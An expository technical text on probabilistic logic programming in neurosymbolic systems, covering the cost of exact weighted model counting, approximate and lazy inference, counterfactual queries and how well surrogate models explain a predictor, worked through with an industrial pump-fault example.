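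Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P hard"), which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Problems in #P involve counting solutions, such as the settings of a group of switches that meet a list of conditions. Problems in the better-known class NP involve deciding only whether a solution exists. Counting is at least as hard, because anyone who knows the number of solutions also knows whether it is zero. All known exact methods for weighted model counting take exponential time on some inputs, and most complexity theorists believe that no fast method exists.

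This result is about the worst inputs, and a particular plant's rules may be easy. *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting* (2025) notes that many counting programs work well in practice. In its experiments, however, ordinary floating-point numbers often underflowed or overflowed during the count. For instance, multiplying 1,100 probabilities of 0.5 gives a number so small that a computer rounds it to zero. Working with logarithms avoids this.

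### Structures that stay cheap

A graph's treewidth is roughly the number of variables that a calculation must track at once while working through the graph piece by piece. For a fixed treewidth, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of variables, but it grows exponentially with treewidth. A line of pumps in which each feeds the next has treewidth 1, so each step needs a table of only four entries, even for 1,000 pumps. A 20-by-20 grid of connected pumps has treewidth 20 and needs tables of about two million entries.

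Digit addition shows how much computation this can save. Two eight-digit numbers have 16 digits in total, with 10¹⁶ possible combinations. But when we add from right to left, each column depends on the finished columns only through the carry. Each column then has at most 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, or 1,600 for the whole sum. In *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), an exact compiler with a suitable arrangement of the variables exploited this chain of carries and scaled well to longer numbers. Exact compilation became infeasible on harder tasks, such as multiplying handwritten numbers.

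A large probability table can also take little computation if its entries follow a pattern. A fault with ten possible causes has a table of 1,024 rows, but a noisy-or model can fill it from only ten numbers. In *Exploiting Structure in Weighted Model Counting Approaches to Probabilistic Inference*, Li, Poupart and van Beek (2014) wrote formulas that use this pattern directly, and solved Bayesian networks that weighted model counting could not solve before.

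Symmetry reduces the computation when objects are interchangeable. If all 40 pumps have the same probability of wear, a question about how many are worn has 41 cases instead of 2⁴⁰. *Approximate Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (Van Bremen and Kuželka, 2020) uses this symmetry to bound a query's probability. A hybrid loses part of this advantage because the regressor gives each pump its own probability of being hot.

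The most useful saving for a hybrid comes from reusing one circuit for many inputs. The circuit's structure depends on the rules, not on the probabilities, so a new forecast changes only the input probabilities, while editing a rule requires compiling again. Evaluation takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov (2026), in *XLOG*, timed this on single-digit addition. The first pass through 256 pairs of images took 71.7 seconds, including compilation, and later passes took 0.25 seconds.

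### Faster hardware

Graphics chips do thousands of identical calculations at once, which suits neural networks better than irregular circuits. KLay (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) sorts the circuit's nodes into layers. Each layer depends only on the results of the one before, so the chip can compute all the nodes in a layer at once. The times below are in milliseconds, for evaluating a circuit and its gradients on 128 examples.

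| Task | Nodes in the original circuit | Node by node, ordinary processor | KLay, ordinary processor | KLay, graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a 4×4 Sudoku | 2,408 | 17 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Finding a path on a 12×12 map | 1,110,234 | 11,485 | 18.6 | 1.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the layers. On the map task, they made the calculation about 600 times faster on the same kind of processor, and the graphics chip made it another 12 times faster. On the Sudoku task, the chip made no difference. The node-by-node baseline is weak, although it was standard in such hybrids. KLay was a little over ten times faster than compiled C code on large random circuits.

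None of this makes the circuit smaller. KLay's circuit for adding two numbers has 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two-digit numbers, and 1,015,867 for three-digit numbers.

XLOG, an engine from the company Brainyblaze Dynamics, also runs the compilation on a graphics chip. Before using a circuit, it proves that the circuit and the formula have the same truth value under every assignment. On one set of test programs, this proof took about 99 per cent of the compilation time, while building the circuits took at most 12 milliseconds. The proof guards against a faulty compiler, but not against mistakes in the earlier steps that produced the formula. On five small programs, XLOG needed about 0.8 seconds per query and was 45 to 100 times slower than ProbLog on an ordinary processor, so a graphics chip is a poor choice for a program the size of the pump's.

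### Sampling and bounds

When the circuit is too large to build, the simplest alternative is to draw random worlds and count those in which the query is true. With 1,000 draws, the estimate of the pump's 0.207 has a standard error of 0.013, and halving that error takes four times as many draws. Evidence makes sampling less efficient because the basic method discards every world that contradicts it. If the evidence has a probability of one in 1,000, a million draws leave about 1,000 usable worlds. *DNF Sampling for ProbLog Inference* (2010) proposes sampling for programs whose proofs are known but whose compiled form would not fit in memory.

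Sampling can also help finish a partly built circuit. *Fast Converging Anytime Model Counting* (Lai, Meel and Yap, 2022) compiles part of the formula and estimates the rest. The estimate is correct on average, and it converged to the exact count on many test problems.

Other methods give up some precision and return a range that is certain to contain the answer. *Knowledge Compilation of Logic Programs Using Approximation Fixpoint Theory* (2015) describes an anytime method, a compiler that a user can stop at any time and still get a lower and an upper bound on the probability.

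### Lazy search: DPNL and ApproxDPNL

Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *DPNL*, do without the circuit. Their algorithm fixes one variable at a time. After each choice it consults an oracle, a procedure that determines whether the query is now certainly true, certainly false or still open. Only open cases need further search. The oracle can simply run the rules and report "open" if they need a value that is not yet fixed, or it can use a logic solver, which settles more cases but takes longer. ApproxDPNL keeps a running lower and upper bound, so it can stop early. For the pump, the search could go like this:

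| Case settled | Fault? | Probability of the case | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0 | 1 |
| Hot | Yes | 0.067 | 0.067 | 1 |
| Not hot, not vibrating | No | 0.653 | 0.067 | 0.347 |
| Not hot, vibrating, worn | Yes | 0.140 | 0.207 | 0.347 |
| Not hot, vibrating, not worn | No | 0.140 | 0.207 | 0.207 |

The full search evaluates four cases instead of eight worlds, and it can often stop sooner. If the plant inspects pumps with a fault probability above 0.40, the search can stop after the second case, because the upper bound is by then 0.347. If the threshold is 0.20, the search must continue to the third case.

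Valentin and colleagues trained models to read digits using pairs of numbers labelled only with their sum. The table gives the reasoning time per training example and the final accuracy on sums.

| Method | 2-digit numbers | 3-digit | 4-digit | 8-digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPNL, exact | 0.030 s, 91% | 0.48 s, 87% | 6.1 s, 83% | timed out |
| ApproxDPNL with a time limit | 0.006 s, 91% | 0.027 s, 86% | 0.27 s, 83% | 1.9 s, 72% |
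| DeepProbLog, exact | 0.48 s, 91% | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| Scallop, three best proofs | 0.024 s, 83% | 0.95 s, 75% | timed out | timed out |
| A-NeSI | 0.027 s, 88% | 0.017 s, 78% | 0.022 s, 59% | 0.014 s, 70% |

ApproxDPNL lost almost no accuracy up to four digits. Its eight-digit result is much less dependable because accuracy had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across runs. The time limit also needs tuning. On 4×4 Sudokus made of handwritten digits, a limit of 0.06 seconds gave 53 per cent accuracy, close to guessing, while 0.08 seconds gave 88 per cent.

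A-NeSI replaces the search with neural networks that learn to imitate its results. Its running time hardly depends on the length of the numbers, but it gives no bounds, so a user can't tell when an answer is far off. The comparison understates its accuracy because all the methods were trained only briefly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that A-NeSI's developers reported 93 per cent accuracy on four-digit numbers after 100 passes through the data.

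Accuracy figures like these depend on more than the inference method. Three systems that use exact inference reached 81, 77 and 43 per cent accuracy at identifying plants from their leaves. Exact inference gives the same probabilities in all three, so the gaps must come from other differences in the systems or their training.

### How approximation affects the explanation

An approximate answer can be close to the exact probability but come with the wrong explanation. Scallop keeps only the most probable proofs. If it kept just one for the pump, it would keep {vibrating, worn} and return a fault probability of 0.15. The derivation shown to the operator would look complete but omit heat. A circuit built from that proof would still return 0.15 after a technician had found the pump very hot.

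Explanations based on sensitivity, meaning how much the answer changes with each input, can fail in a worse way, by getting the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose compilation stops when the circuit contains only the branch "not hot, vibrating, worn". Its output of 0.140 is a valid lower bound on the fault probability. But raising the probability of heat by 0.05 lowers this output by 0.0075, while the true fault probability rises by 0.043, so an operator would wrongly conclude that heat protects the pump.

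AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) describes such reversals in the gradients of partial circuits. Its method, LUBAC, adds a second circuit that gives an upper bound. In the pump example, if the search has also established that a cool, steady pump has no fault, the upper bound rises by 0.035 for the same change in heat. The average of the changes in the two bounds is an increase of 0.014, which is too small but has the right sign. Using both circuits limits the error in the gradient, although its direction can still be wrong when the bounds are loose. The developers tested LUBAC on learning the parameters of Bayesian networks, not on explanations.

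Sampling leaves few cases to explain. About ten of 50 sampled worlds have a fault, so the share of faults in which the pump is hot is estimated at 0.32 ± 0.15. With a trained approximation, the rules may still provide a valid derivation, but the probability reported with it comes from a second neural network that is as hard to interpret as the predictor.

These problems matter much less in training. Marra, Genevès and colleagues point out that training can rely on approximate signals that take little computation, while guarantees on individual outputs may need far more. ApproxDPNL learned well with error budgets of 0.4 and 0.5 on the digit sums. These budgets must be multiplicative, since an additive budget of 0.5 would stop the search before it started. With a multiplicative budget of 0.5, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of 1.5, so the pump's 0.207 could appear as anything from 0.14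 to 0.31. A builder can train with loose approximations and then compute the exact answer, or tight bounds, for the few cases that an operator will read.

### Can symbolic inference scale?

Marra, Genevès and colleagues argue that how much computation exact inference takes depends on the representation, the question, the structure of the problem and the accuracy required. They call the common view that exact inference limits hybrids to toy problems a misconception. Genevès is also an author of the DPNL paper, so he is partly defending his own approach.

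The digit sums support the reply. DPNL's exact search took 13 to 16 times longer for each added digit. At that rate, one eight-digit sum would take two to five days, but working column by column gives the same exact answer after considering 1,600 cases. The timeouts in the table therefore show the limits of particular methods on a problem that is easy to solve.

However, somebody has to find the structure, and it may not exist. Even rules that are easy to read can take a very long time to compute. For example, two short rules can define whether one point in a network can be reached from another. In Valentin and colleagues' tests of this problem, ProbLog was the faster system on networks of up to five nodes but timed out from seven. DPNL with a logic solver finished at seven nodes, but larger networks required an oracle written by hand for the task.

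Marra, Genevès and colleagues also cite a protein design system that trains on thousands of interacting amino acids. It replaces the global calculation with local approximations during training, then makes predictions by using a solver to search for good sequences. The pump's operator needs a probability, though, and this system is evidence only that rules can work with learned models on a large scale, not that anyone can compute exact probabilities there.

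An engineer can test how circuit size grows by compiling the plant's own rules for 5, 10 and 20 pumps and counting the nodes in each circuit. If the count doubles each time, a circuit for 40 pumps will be manageable. If it grows a hundredfold, the engineer should look for a better variable order or a narrower query before buying faster hardware.

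## Reading an explanation out of the model

A fault probability of 0.207 isn't enough for an operator to decide what to do. The same program can answer at least five more questions about pump 7, and the answers don't always identify the same cause.

| Question | What to read | Answer for pump 7 |
|---|---|---|
| How could a fault arise? | The proofs | Vibrating and worn, 0.15; hot, 0.067 |
| It has a fault. What condition is it in? | The most probable complete state | Not hot, vibrating, worn: 0.68 |
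| Which fact would change the forecast most? | Sensitivity | Heat: 0.15 without it, 1 with it |
| It has a fault. How likely is each cause? | Posterior probabilities | Vibrating and worn, 0.72; hot, 0.32 |
| Would it have failed if it had been cool? | A counterfactual | Yes, with probability 0.72 |

### Proofs and the most probable state

*On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* requires proofs to be minimal. Because {hot} is enough to prove the fault, {hot, worn} doesn't count as a proof. The pump's two proofs are {vibrating, worn}, with probability 0.15, and {hot}, with probability 0.067. A system that displays only the most probable proof would therefore show vibration and wear.

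Pump 7 probably has no fault, so the operator may want to know why. There are also two proofs of this: {not hot, not vibrating}, with probability 0.65, and {not hot, not worn}, with probability 0.47.

The most probable complete state gives every fact a value. Once a technician has confirmed a fault, this state is "not hot, vibrating, worn", with probability 0.140 / 0.207, or 0.68. Vidal (2024), in *Explaining Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, objects that such a state can include facts irrelevant to the conclusion and doesn't show the chain of inference. In the plant with 40 pumps, the state would list 120 facts, only three of which concern pump 7.

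Vidal also notes that the most probable state may not contain the most probable proof. This would happen to pump 7 if the standard deviation of its temperature forecast were 6 °C instead of 4 °C. The probability of heat would then be 0.159, making {hot} the most probable proof, just ahead of {vibrating, worn} at 0.15. But the most probable state with a fault would still be "not hot, vibrating, worn", at 0.841 × 0.15 = 0.126, because the 0.159 for a hot pump is divided among four states, none of which exceeds 0.056. An operator would therefore check the cooling after reading the proof, but check for wear after reading the state.

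### Changing one fact, and learning of a fault

The next table shows how the fault probability changes when a fact is known to be false or true. The last column shows the reverse inference, from a confirmed fault to the facts.

| Fact | Probability beforehand | Fault probability if false | Fault probability if true | Probability after a confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 0.067 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.32 |
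| Vibrating | 0.30 | 0.067 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Worn | 0.50 | 0.067 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

A fact's sensitivity is the difference between the two middle columns, which is 0.85 for heat, 0.47 for vibration and 0.28 for wear. If the other facts' probabilities stay fixed, multiplying a fact's sensitivity by any change in its probability gives the exact change in the fault probability. Heat has the greatest sensitivity, although the most probable proof doesn't use it.

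Sensitivities change as evidence arrives. If the technician finds that the pump isn't vibrating, the sensitivity of wear falls to zero. If the pump is both vibrating and worn, the sensitivity of heat falls to zero, because vibration and wear together already imply the fault. A display therefore has to recompute the sensitivities after every reading.

Given a confirmed fault, the combination "vibrating and worn" has probability 0.15 / 0.207 = 0.725, and "hot" has probability 0.324. These add up to 1.049 because both include the 4.9 per cent of faulty pumps in which both causes are present. To show shares that add up to 1, the display needs three separate cases: vibration and wear without heat (0.676), heat without that combination (0.275), and all three symptoms (0.049). The same update can revise the regressor's temperature forecast.

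A cause with a high posterior may have little effect. Wear has the highest posterior in the table, 0.84, but half of all pumps are worn anyway. *Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks* (2012) presents a method that labels each proposed cause by how much it changes the probability of the outcome, and considers only variables that can causally influence the outcome. Ranking the causes by effect reverses their order. Heat raises the fault probability from 0.207 to 1, vibration raises it to 0.53, and wear raises it to 0.35. A technician deciding what to look for in a broken pump needs the posteriors, while an engineer deciding which readings should trigger an alarm needs the effects.

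### Counterfactuals

Suppose the plant manager asks whether better cooling would have prevented the fault in pump 7. For a pump that nobody has examined, forcing `hot` to be false gives a fault probability of 0.15. But pump 7 has already failed, which is evidence about its vibration and wear. Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023), in *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, brought the standard method for such questions, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, into ProbLog. It has three steps:

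1. Abduction updates the probabilities of the facts in light of the evidence. Given the fault, the pump is vibrating and worn with probability 0.725.
2. Action changes the program, here by making `hot` false.
3. Prediction computes the query in the changed program with the updated probabilities. The fault still follows whenever the pump is vibrating and worn, so the answer is 0.725.

Cooling would therefore have prevented the fault with probability 0.275. The first step has to keep the joint distribution of the facts, because they are no longer independent once we know about the fault. Multiplying the separate posteriors for vibration and wear, 0.77 and 0.84, would give the wrong joint probability, 0.65. More evidence can change the answer a lot. If the technician had found the failed pump hot, the probability that cooling would have prevented the fault would be 0.85.

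Kiesel and colleagues use an example in which a sprinkler runs only in spring and summer, when the probability of rain is 0.1. In autumn and winter, it is 0.6. Either rain or the sprinkler makes the road slippery. If we see that the sprinkler is on and the road is slippery, it must be spring or summer, so the probability that the road would have been slippery without the sprinkler is 0.1. With no evidence about the season, that probability would be 0.35.

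A single program can't handle this query directly. Once we have switched the sprinkler off in the program, the observation that it was on has probability zero. Kiesel and colleagues therefore copy the rules, an approach called a twin network. One copy receives the evidence and the other receives the change, while both use the same probabilistic facts. For the pump, the second copy needs only one line, because the rule about heat no longer applies:

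```
fault_if_cool :- vibrating, worn.
```

The probability of `fault_if_cool` given `fault` is 0.725.

The copy can increase the computation needed for inference. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) proves that if the original network has treewidth w, the twin network has treewidth at most 2w + 1. For a line of pumps, the treewidth goes from 1 to at most 3, and the largest table grows from four entries to at most 16. For the 20-by-20 grid, the treewidth goes from 20 to at most 41, so the largest table could grow from two million entries to four trillion.

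### Single world intervention programs

*Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, by Habib, Belle and He (2026), presents a method that changes the program without copying it. The method deletes the rules that conclude the changed statement, as any intervention does. Where other rules use that statement as a condition, it substitutes a new statement with the fixed value. The pump's first rule would become `fault :- hot_fixed`, with `hot_fixed` false. On randomly generated programs about routes through a graph, the method took about 65 per cent as long as the twin network.

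The method requires the probabilistic facts to determine whether every derived statement is true, even after an intervention. Programs without cycles, such as the pump's, always meet this condition. Habib and colleagues leave an extension to DeepProbLog for future work, but the pump's program doesn't need it because the frozen regressor's output is already an ordinary probability when the program runs.

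A more serious problem is that the published procedure applies the evidence inside the changed program, which is safe only if the change could not have affected what was observed. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (2012) explains that an intervention does not change variables that are not downstream of it. Wear is not downstream of heat, so the procedure correctly gives a worn pump a fault probability of 0.30 with heat removed. But a fault is downstream of heat. In the changed program, the evidence `fault` means that a cool pump failed, so the procedure gives a fault probability of 1 instead of 0.725.

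Habib and colleagues prove the method correct with the evidence in a separate, unchanged copy of the program. This gives the right answer but brings back the copy that the method had removed. Their experiments compare running times and treewidths but not answers, so the time saved may not carry over to questions that start from a known failure, and the twin network is safer for those questions.

### One table, several counterfactuals

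A counterfactual's probability can also depend on how the program is written. Suppose hot pumps fail with probability 0.80 and cool ones with probability 0.15. The probability of necessity is the chance that a hot pump that failed would have kept working if it had been cool. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) cites examples by Pearl in which a causal Bayesian network determines only a range for this probability. For the pumps, the range is 0.81 to 1.

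A program returns a single number from that range. If it has one probabilistic fact for each row of the table, the answer is 0.85. If it uses a noisy-or, in which whatever makes cool pumps fail also acts on hot ones, the answer is 0.81. Both programs reproduce the table exactly. Nobody can tell from records which is right, because a pump can't be observed both hot and cool at once. Before relying on a counterfactual, an engineer should check that each probabilistic fact stands for a real mechanism, such as a bad bearing.

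### Turning traces into sentences

A proof is easiest to turn into text if the programmer supplies a phrase for each statement. In Vidal's proposal, the programmer annotates `covid(A)` with the phrase "A has covid-19", and software joins the phrases with "because" and "and" in the order of the proof. For the pump, this would give "Pump 7 has a fault because it is vibrating and it is worn", with the probability 0.15 beside it. Vidal left building and evaluating such a tool to future work.

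That sentence is misleading because nobody has observed the vibration, the wear or the fault. A better template would produce "Pump 7 may have a fault. The most likely reason is vibration combined with wear, which has a probability of 15 per cent."

HESIP produces sentences about the outputs of an image classifier. Salam, Schwitter and Orgun, in *Human-understandable and Machine-processable Explanations for Sub-symbolic Predictions*, describe how it works:

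1. A neural network classifies an image and gives a probability.
2. HESIP selects similar images and runs the network on them. Those with at least the original's probability count as positive examples, and the rest as negative.
3. A separate object detector finds the objects in each image, and HESIP works out their colours and positions relative to each other.
4. A probabilistic logic system called cplint learns a rule from the examples.
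5. HESIP reorders the rule's conditions into clauses with a subject and a verb, removes repetition, and uses a grammar to write the sentence.

In one task the network recognises houses, which consist of a triangle resting on a square. HESIP generates a sentence to the effect that an object is a house if it contains a blue triangle on a green square. A user can edit this sentence, and HESIP can use the same grammar to convert it back into a rule.

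Salam and colleagues tested 1,000 images from each of three datasets and found 100, 100 and 99.9 per cent of the explanations correct. They counted an explanation as correct if it described the image accurately and without repetition. They also checked the grammar by converting sentences back into rules. But they did not test whether the rules matched the network's behaviour or whether people understood the sentences.

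In the house example, the learned rule requires blue and green, although colour is irrelevant under the researchers' definition of a house. Even if the rule is worded accurately, a reader can't tell whether the network relies on colour or the similar images simply had the same colours. The way HESIP chooses its examples may also distort the rule. If the network gives the original image 0.99 and a similar one 0.98, HESIP treats the similar one as a negative example, even though the network classifies both as houses with near certainty.

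*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) also explains image labels with rules about named concepts, and picks the rule with the highest score. Each score uses only the predictions for the concepts in its rule, so a rule with two concepts and a rule with four are judged on different evidence. The paper states that the scores are therefore not posterior probabilities, even though they add up to 1, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that the rule is 70 per cent likely to be the right one.

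### When there are hundreds of proofs

When a query has only two proofs, an operator can read both. In the earlier example, ten independent proofs together give a query probability of 0.80, but any single proof accounts for only 19 per cent of that, and three together account for 48 per cent. A display that shows the best few proofs should also show how much of the query's probability they cover.

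The system can estimate this without finding every proof. *Lazy Explanation-Based Approximation for Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2015) describes a search that gets a lower bound from the most probable proofs of the query and an upper bound from the most probable proofs of its negation. The search continues until time runs out. If the bounds are 0.4 and 0.8, the proofs of the query found so far cover at least half of its probability.

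Many long lists of proofs are repetitive and can be shortened without losing information. Suppose water passes through ten stations in turn, each with two pumps, either of which is enough. There are 1,024 proofs that water gets through, one for each choice of pumps. *Infinite probability computation by cyclic explanation graphs* (2013) describes a more compact form that defines each intermediate goal once and refers to it wherever it is needed. The water example then takes ten lines of the form "station 3 works if pump 3a or pump 3b works", plus one that requires all ten stations to work.

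Negation also increases the number of proofs. In one of Vidal's examples, a person is protected from infection if they wear a certain mask, or if they are vaccinated and not vulnerable. He counts 12 ways for one person to be unprotected and 144 for two people, though a later example in the same paper has nine for one person. Most differ only in details such as which other mask the person wore. Vidal replaces them with one expression: the person did not wear the protective mask, and was either unvaccinated or both vulnerable and not young.

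In *Explanations as Programs in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Vidal, 2022), the user marks which predicates an explanation should show, and the rest are hidden. For example, a plant manager might see only which pumps have faults, while a technician also sees heat, vibration and wear.

For very large models, browsing may work better than a list. *Exploring Probabilistic Soft Logic as a framework for integrating top-down and bottom-up processing of language in a task context* (2020) describes an interface that shows one statement at a time. A "why" list gives the rules that push the statement's value up, and a "why not" list gives those that push it down. Each rule is written as a sentence with links to the other statements it involves. This keeps every screen short, but the user must choose which links to follow and may miss the most important one.

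### Is a proof an explanation?

In *Interview with Luc De Raedt* (Demers, 2025), De Raedt, one of ProbLog's creators, argued that symbolic methods are explainable by nature because "the proof is, in a sense, the explanation". He added that in a hybrid system the proof can be part of the explanation, but it doesn't let him look deep inside the neural network.

A good argument for this view is that, when inference is exact, the proof is part of the calculation that produced the answer, whereas HESIP's rule comes from a second model trained on the network's outputs. An engineer can check each step of the pump's proof, remove a fact and see the conclusion change.

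Marra, Genevès and colleagues reply that such an explanation is faithful only to the symbolic computation, so it goes back only as far as the predictor's output. A forecast of 84 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C and one of 78 °C with a standard deviation of 8 °C both give heat a probability of 0.067. The proofs and their probabilities are identical, but the first pump is running warm and the second has a less certain forecast. Writing the temperature distribution into the program, as DeepSeaProbLog does, would reveal this difference but wouldn't explain why the regressor forecast 78 °C.

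A builder could make the proof cover a tree ensemble completely by translating the trees into rules, but the proof would then contain the thousands of comparisons that make a large ensemble unreadable. A proof therefore explains something to a person only if it is short and uses familiar concepts. Marra, Genevès and colleagues similarly call a hybrid interpretable only if its symbolic reasoning has limited complexity and its learned and symbolic parts give the symbols the same meaning. A proof can't show that a network has learned the wrong meaning for a symbol such as "worn".

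Rückschloß and Weitkämper count a proof as a causal explanation only if its rules also run from cause to effect. A program can use the rule "the pump is hot if its thermal alarm has sounded" to prove that a pump is hot, but that proof isn't a causal explanation, because the alarm didn't heat the pump.

De Raedt and his critics agree that the proof leaves out the predictor's computation, so the display should mark which lines came from the predictor. For pump 7, the line for heat should read "forecast by the regressor, probability 0.067" rather than "the pump is hot", and it should look different from lines that report a technician's observations. To explain the predictor itself, Marra, Genevès and colleagues suggest tracing the network's internal computation or training a replacement model.

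## Checking a separate explanatory model against the predictor

Engineers can build a surrogate in whatever form operators find easiest to read, such as a Bayesian network or a short list of rules. But a surrogate can match the predictor's outputs closely and still explain them with reasons the predictor doesn't use, so someone has to compare the two models before an operator relies on the explanation.

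### LINDA-BN: a network around one prediction

Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models*, fit a small Bayesian network around a single prediction, using a method called LINDA-BN. For a classifier that predicts whether pump 7 is hot, the steps would be:

1. Scale every reading to run from 0 to 1, and make 300 copies of the pump's readings, moving each reading at random by up to 0.1 either way. A current of 0.60 becomes a value between 0.50 and 0.70.
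2. Ask the predictor to classify each copy.
3. Sort each reading into four ranges, because the network's tables need a handful of values.
4. Learn a network from the 300 rows by hill climbing, which repeatedly makes whichever small change to the arrows most improves the fit, with a penalty for complexity.
5. Compute the probability of each variable, including the predicted class.
6. Show the whole network if it has at most ten variables. Otherwise, show only the Markov blanket of the predicted class.

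The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once we know their values, the other variables give no further information about it. In the pump network, the blanket of heat consists of its child, fault, and fault's other parents, vibration and wear. For one patient in a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, the blanket of the predicted class contained only six features.

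If the predictor classifies 30 of the 300 copies as hot, the network gives "hot" a probability of about 0.10. This probability describes the copies, not the chance that pump 7 is hot, and it changes with the size of the perturbation. On a diabetes dataset, very small perturbations led LINDA-BN to rate 92 per cent of predictions as "high confidence". With perturbations of half the feature range, almost 90 per cent lost that rating.

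The ratings are meant to warn users about wrong predictions. A prediction gets "high confidence" if nearly all the copies have the same class and the features point to it. "Contrast" means that most copies have the opposite class, and "uncertain" that the copies are divided. A fourth rating, for a class unconnected to any feature, never occurred with perturbations of 0.1. These are the results on the diabetes test cases:

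| Prediction | High confidence | Contrast | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, correct | 76% | 18% | 6% |
| No diabetes, correct | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Diabetes, wrong | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| No diabetes, wrong | 86% | 0% | 14% |

Most of the errors got the "high confidence" rating. Moreira and colleagues conclude that contrast mostly coincides with errors, but on these test cases it was slightly more common among correct predictions of diabetes than among wrong ones. The percentages are rough, since they are consistent with only seven errors of each kind. The rating can still miss errors, because small perturbations show whether a prediction is close to changing, and a wrong prediction may not be.

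If all 300 copies have the same class, the data can't show which readings matter, so the most confident explanations are based on the least evidence. Moreira and colleagues compared LINDA-BN with other methods on individual examples, but reported no fidelity figure and did not test it with users.

### Fidelity figures that measure different things

*LaPLACE* (Minn, 2023) also learns a Markov blanket from perturbed copies, using 5,000 of them. Independence tests select the features, so the user doesn't have to decide how many to show. Minn compares the method with LIME, which fits a small linear model around one prediction, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. LaPLACE's "local accuracy" was between 0.965 and 1.000, compared with 0.921 to 0.959 for LIME and SHAP.

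However, this figure is the F1 score on test data of classifiers that use only the selected features. It shows that the features are informative, not that the surrogate agrees with the predictor. The perfect score was for predicting whether defendants reoffend, which suggests that one of the 27 features reveals the outcome.

In *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2018) measured how often their explanations agreed with the network. A deep relational machine is a neural network whose inputs are yes-or-no features defined in first-order logic, such as whether a molecule contains two connected rings of particular kinds. To explain a prediction about a molecule, their method searches for a combination of features that is true of that molecule and forms a rule matching the network's predictions on similar molecules. The rule's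 fidelity, the share of those similar molecules on which it agrees with the network, averaged between 0.87 and 0.99 on seven datasets.

Those averages come from neighbourhoods of only three to 19 molecules each. On one dataset, enlarging the neighbourhood from five molecules to 20 lowered fidelity from 0.99 to 0.96. The rules usually had one to three features, although the networks had thousands of inputs. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test how well people understood the rules.

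In *Explanation of Deep Learning Models via Logic Rules Enhanced by Embeddings Analysis*, Contreras, Schumacher and Calvaresi (2024) combine the two forms of surrogate. They extract rules from a neural network that recommends meals, then build a Bayesian network from the rules' predictions and the training data. The rule sets had fidelities of 0.87 to 0.98 but contained about 41 to 53 terms. All the users were simulated.

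### Where the surrogate agrees

For a predictor that outputs a class, fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same class. For probabilities or temperatures, a common measure is the average squared difference between the surrogate g and the predictor f:

$$D(g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\big)^2$$

High fidelity may be easy to achieve. If a predictor raises an alarm for 30 pumps in 1,000, a surrogate that never raises an alarm has 97 per cent fidelity. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, therefore compares the surrogate's disagreement with the predictor, D(g), to that of a simple reference such as a constant, D(r), and calculates 1 − D(g)/D(r). A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the predictor, and 0 means no improvement on the reference.

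Burger also shows how an average can hide poor agreement near the case being explained. He fitted surrogates around each of 50 inputs at which a neural network was almost evenly split between two classes. The score averaged 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 close to the input, where 4 per cent of the test points lay. The network is harder to imitate at such borderline inputs than at most others, but an operator is likely to ask about them.

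Fidelity can be worst on the predictor's errors. Suppose a predictor makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and a surrogate disagrees with it in 50 cases, giving 95 per cent fidelity. Nothing in that figure prevents this:

| | Surrogate agrees | Surrogate disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor right | 950 | 0 |
| Predictor wrong | 0 | 50 |

With a yes-or-no output, this surrogate is right every time, so it can't explain any of the predictor's errors. An engineer who asks why the predictor missed a fault will get reasons for predicting the fault. If the 50 disagreements all fell on cases that the predictor got right, fidelity would still be 95 per cent, but the surrogate would copy every error and add 50 of its own, reducing its accuracy to 90 per cent. Anyone using a surrogate to investigate errors should therefore measure its fidelity on known errors separately.

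*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found a similar gap with real data on medical insurance costs. A neural network explained 87 per cent of the variance in costs. A linear surrogate reproduced 92 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs but explained only 67 per cent of the variance in costs, while a linear model trained directly on the costs explained 78 per cent. These figures imply that much of the network's remaining error followed a linear pattern, so a better-trained network might show a smaller gap. Even so, a surrogate's high fidelity to the network doesn't make it a good model of the costs.

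More flexible surrogates can raise fidelity. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) replaced straight lines with curves built from several segments and changed how the neighbourhood was sampled. This reduced the surrogate's error by 32 per cent on average compared with other local methods, though lower error doesn't establish that the reasons are right.

### Equal fidelity, different reasons

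Suppose current and load always rise together in a plant's pumps. One surrogate explains the predictor's classifications of pumps as hot by a current above 12 amperes, and another explains them by a load above 80 per cent. The two may agree with the predictor equally often, but an operator will check the wiring after reading the first and reduce the load after reading the second.

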